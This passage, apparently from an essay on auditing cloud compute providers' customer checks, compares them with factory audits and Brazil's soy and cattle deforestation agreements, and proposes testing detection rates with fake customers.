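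For cloud audits, the finding about returning auditors conflicts with Duflo and colleagues' point that auditors need time to learn a client's books. A new team each year would have no history with the provider but might spend months working out how its billing system records resellers. Replacing half the team every year is a possible compromise, but no one has tested it on cloud providers. The factory study counted a team as familiar if even one member had returned, so a half-replaced team would still have counted as familiar.

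A certificate can also fail completely. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. A few weeks later, hundreds of workers died there in a fire, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows, which the standard forbids. Almost anyone who tried the doors could have found these violations. A cloud customer who lies about its purpose leaves no evidence this obvious.

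### Soy and cattle in Brazil

Brazilian farming is the best-known case of companies combining satellite images with purchase records to check a promise. In the 2006 Amazon Soy Moratorium, the main soy traders agreed not to buy soy from recently cleared land in the Amazon. Large slaughterhouses began making similar commitments for cattle in 2009. A slaughterhouse can compare a ranch's boundaries with satellite images and refuse to buy if the owner has cleared forest there.

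Both kinds of agreement changed behaviour. Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020) concluded that Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation. Gibbs, Munger and colleagues (2016) found that slaughterhouses that had signed the cattle agreements began to avoid ranches with recent clearing. But Alix-Garcia and Gibbs (2017) found that some of the clearing moved to land the cattle agreements didn't effectively control, and that this leakage undermined the agreements' benefit to forests.

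The main gap is among indirect suppliers. A calf may be born on one ranch and fattened on another before it reaches the slaughterhouse, which usually checks only the last ranch. A rancher who has cleared forest can therefore sell young animals to a neighbour with a clean record. Even an honest check by the slaughterhouse can miss this, much as a cloud provider can verify a reseller without learning who uses the chips.

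This method would work poorly for cloud compute because satellites can see a cleared field but not a customer's workload. The ways of getting around it are more relevant. A customer rejected by one provider can rent from a less careful one, so a provider may keep its promise without reducing dangerous uses of AI overall. Measuring this effect would require records from many providers, just as the study of leakage required data on more than the slaughterhouses' own suppliers.

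The moratorium also shows how fragile a voluntary agreement can be. In August 2025, Brazil's competition authority ordered it suspended while investigating whether the traders were acting as a cartel, and the traders' association challenged the order in court. In January 2026, the association announced that it was withdrawing from the agreement. Cloud providers that jointly set rules on which customers to serve could face a similar complaint.

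### Creating a known fact at a cloud provider

In the factory and farming studies, the supplier usually commits the violation itself. It can fix a locked exit or filter its wastewater and keep its customers. When a cloud customer breaks the rules, the provider often has to give up that customer's business, so it has an additional reason not to find out. A rate of false reporting from Gujarat therefore can't serve as an estimate of the rate in cloud audits, which might be higher or lower.

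Cloud computing also has no equivalent of the engineers' second reading of the particles in a chimney, because no instrument shows what a customer intends to do with a model. Researchers could instead create the facts that a monitor should report. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it.

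A tester could set up 20 customers with faults that a cloud provider has promised to catch, such as a false address or a hidden owner, and try to rent chips from the provider in their names. If the provider caught 15 of them, the estimated detection probability would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 91%. The tester could measure the false alarm rate by adding honest customers with unusual but legitimate businesses.

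The provider's management would have to agree to the test and keep it secret from the staff who check customers. The tester would have to avoid using real people's identities. The result would cover only the kinds of deception the tester thought of, and a provider that knew when the test was coming could be unusually careful that month. Even so, a buyer would learn how often the provider's checks catch a customer known to be lying, which is not in any of the audit reports from the earlier examples.
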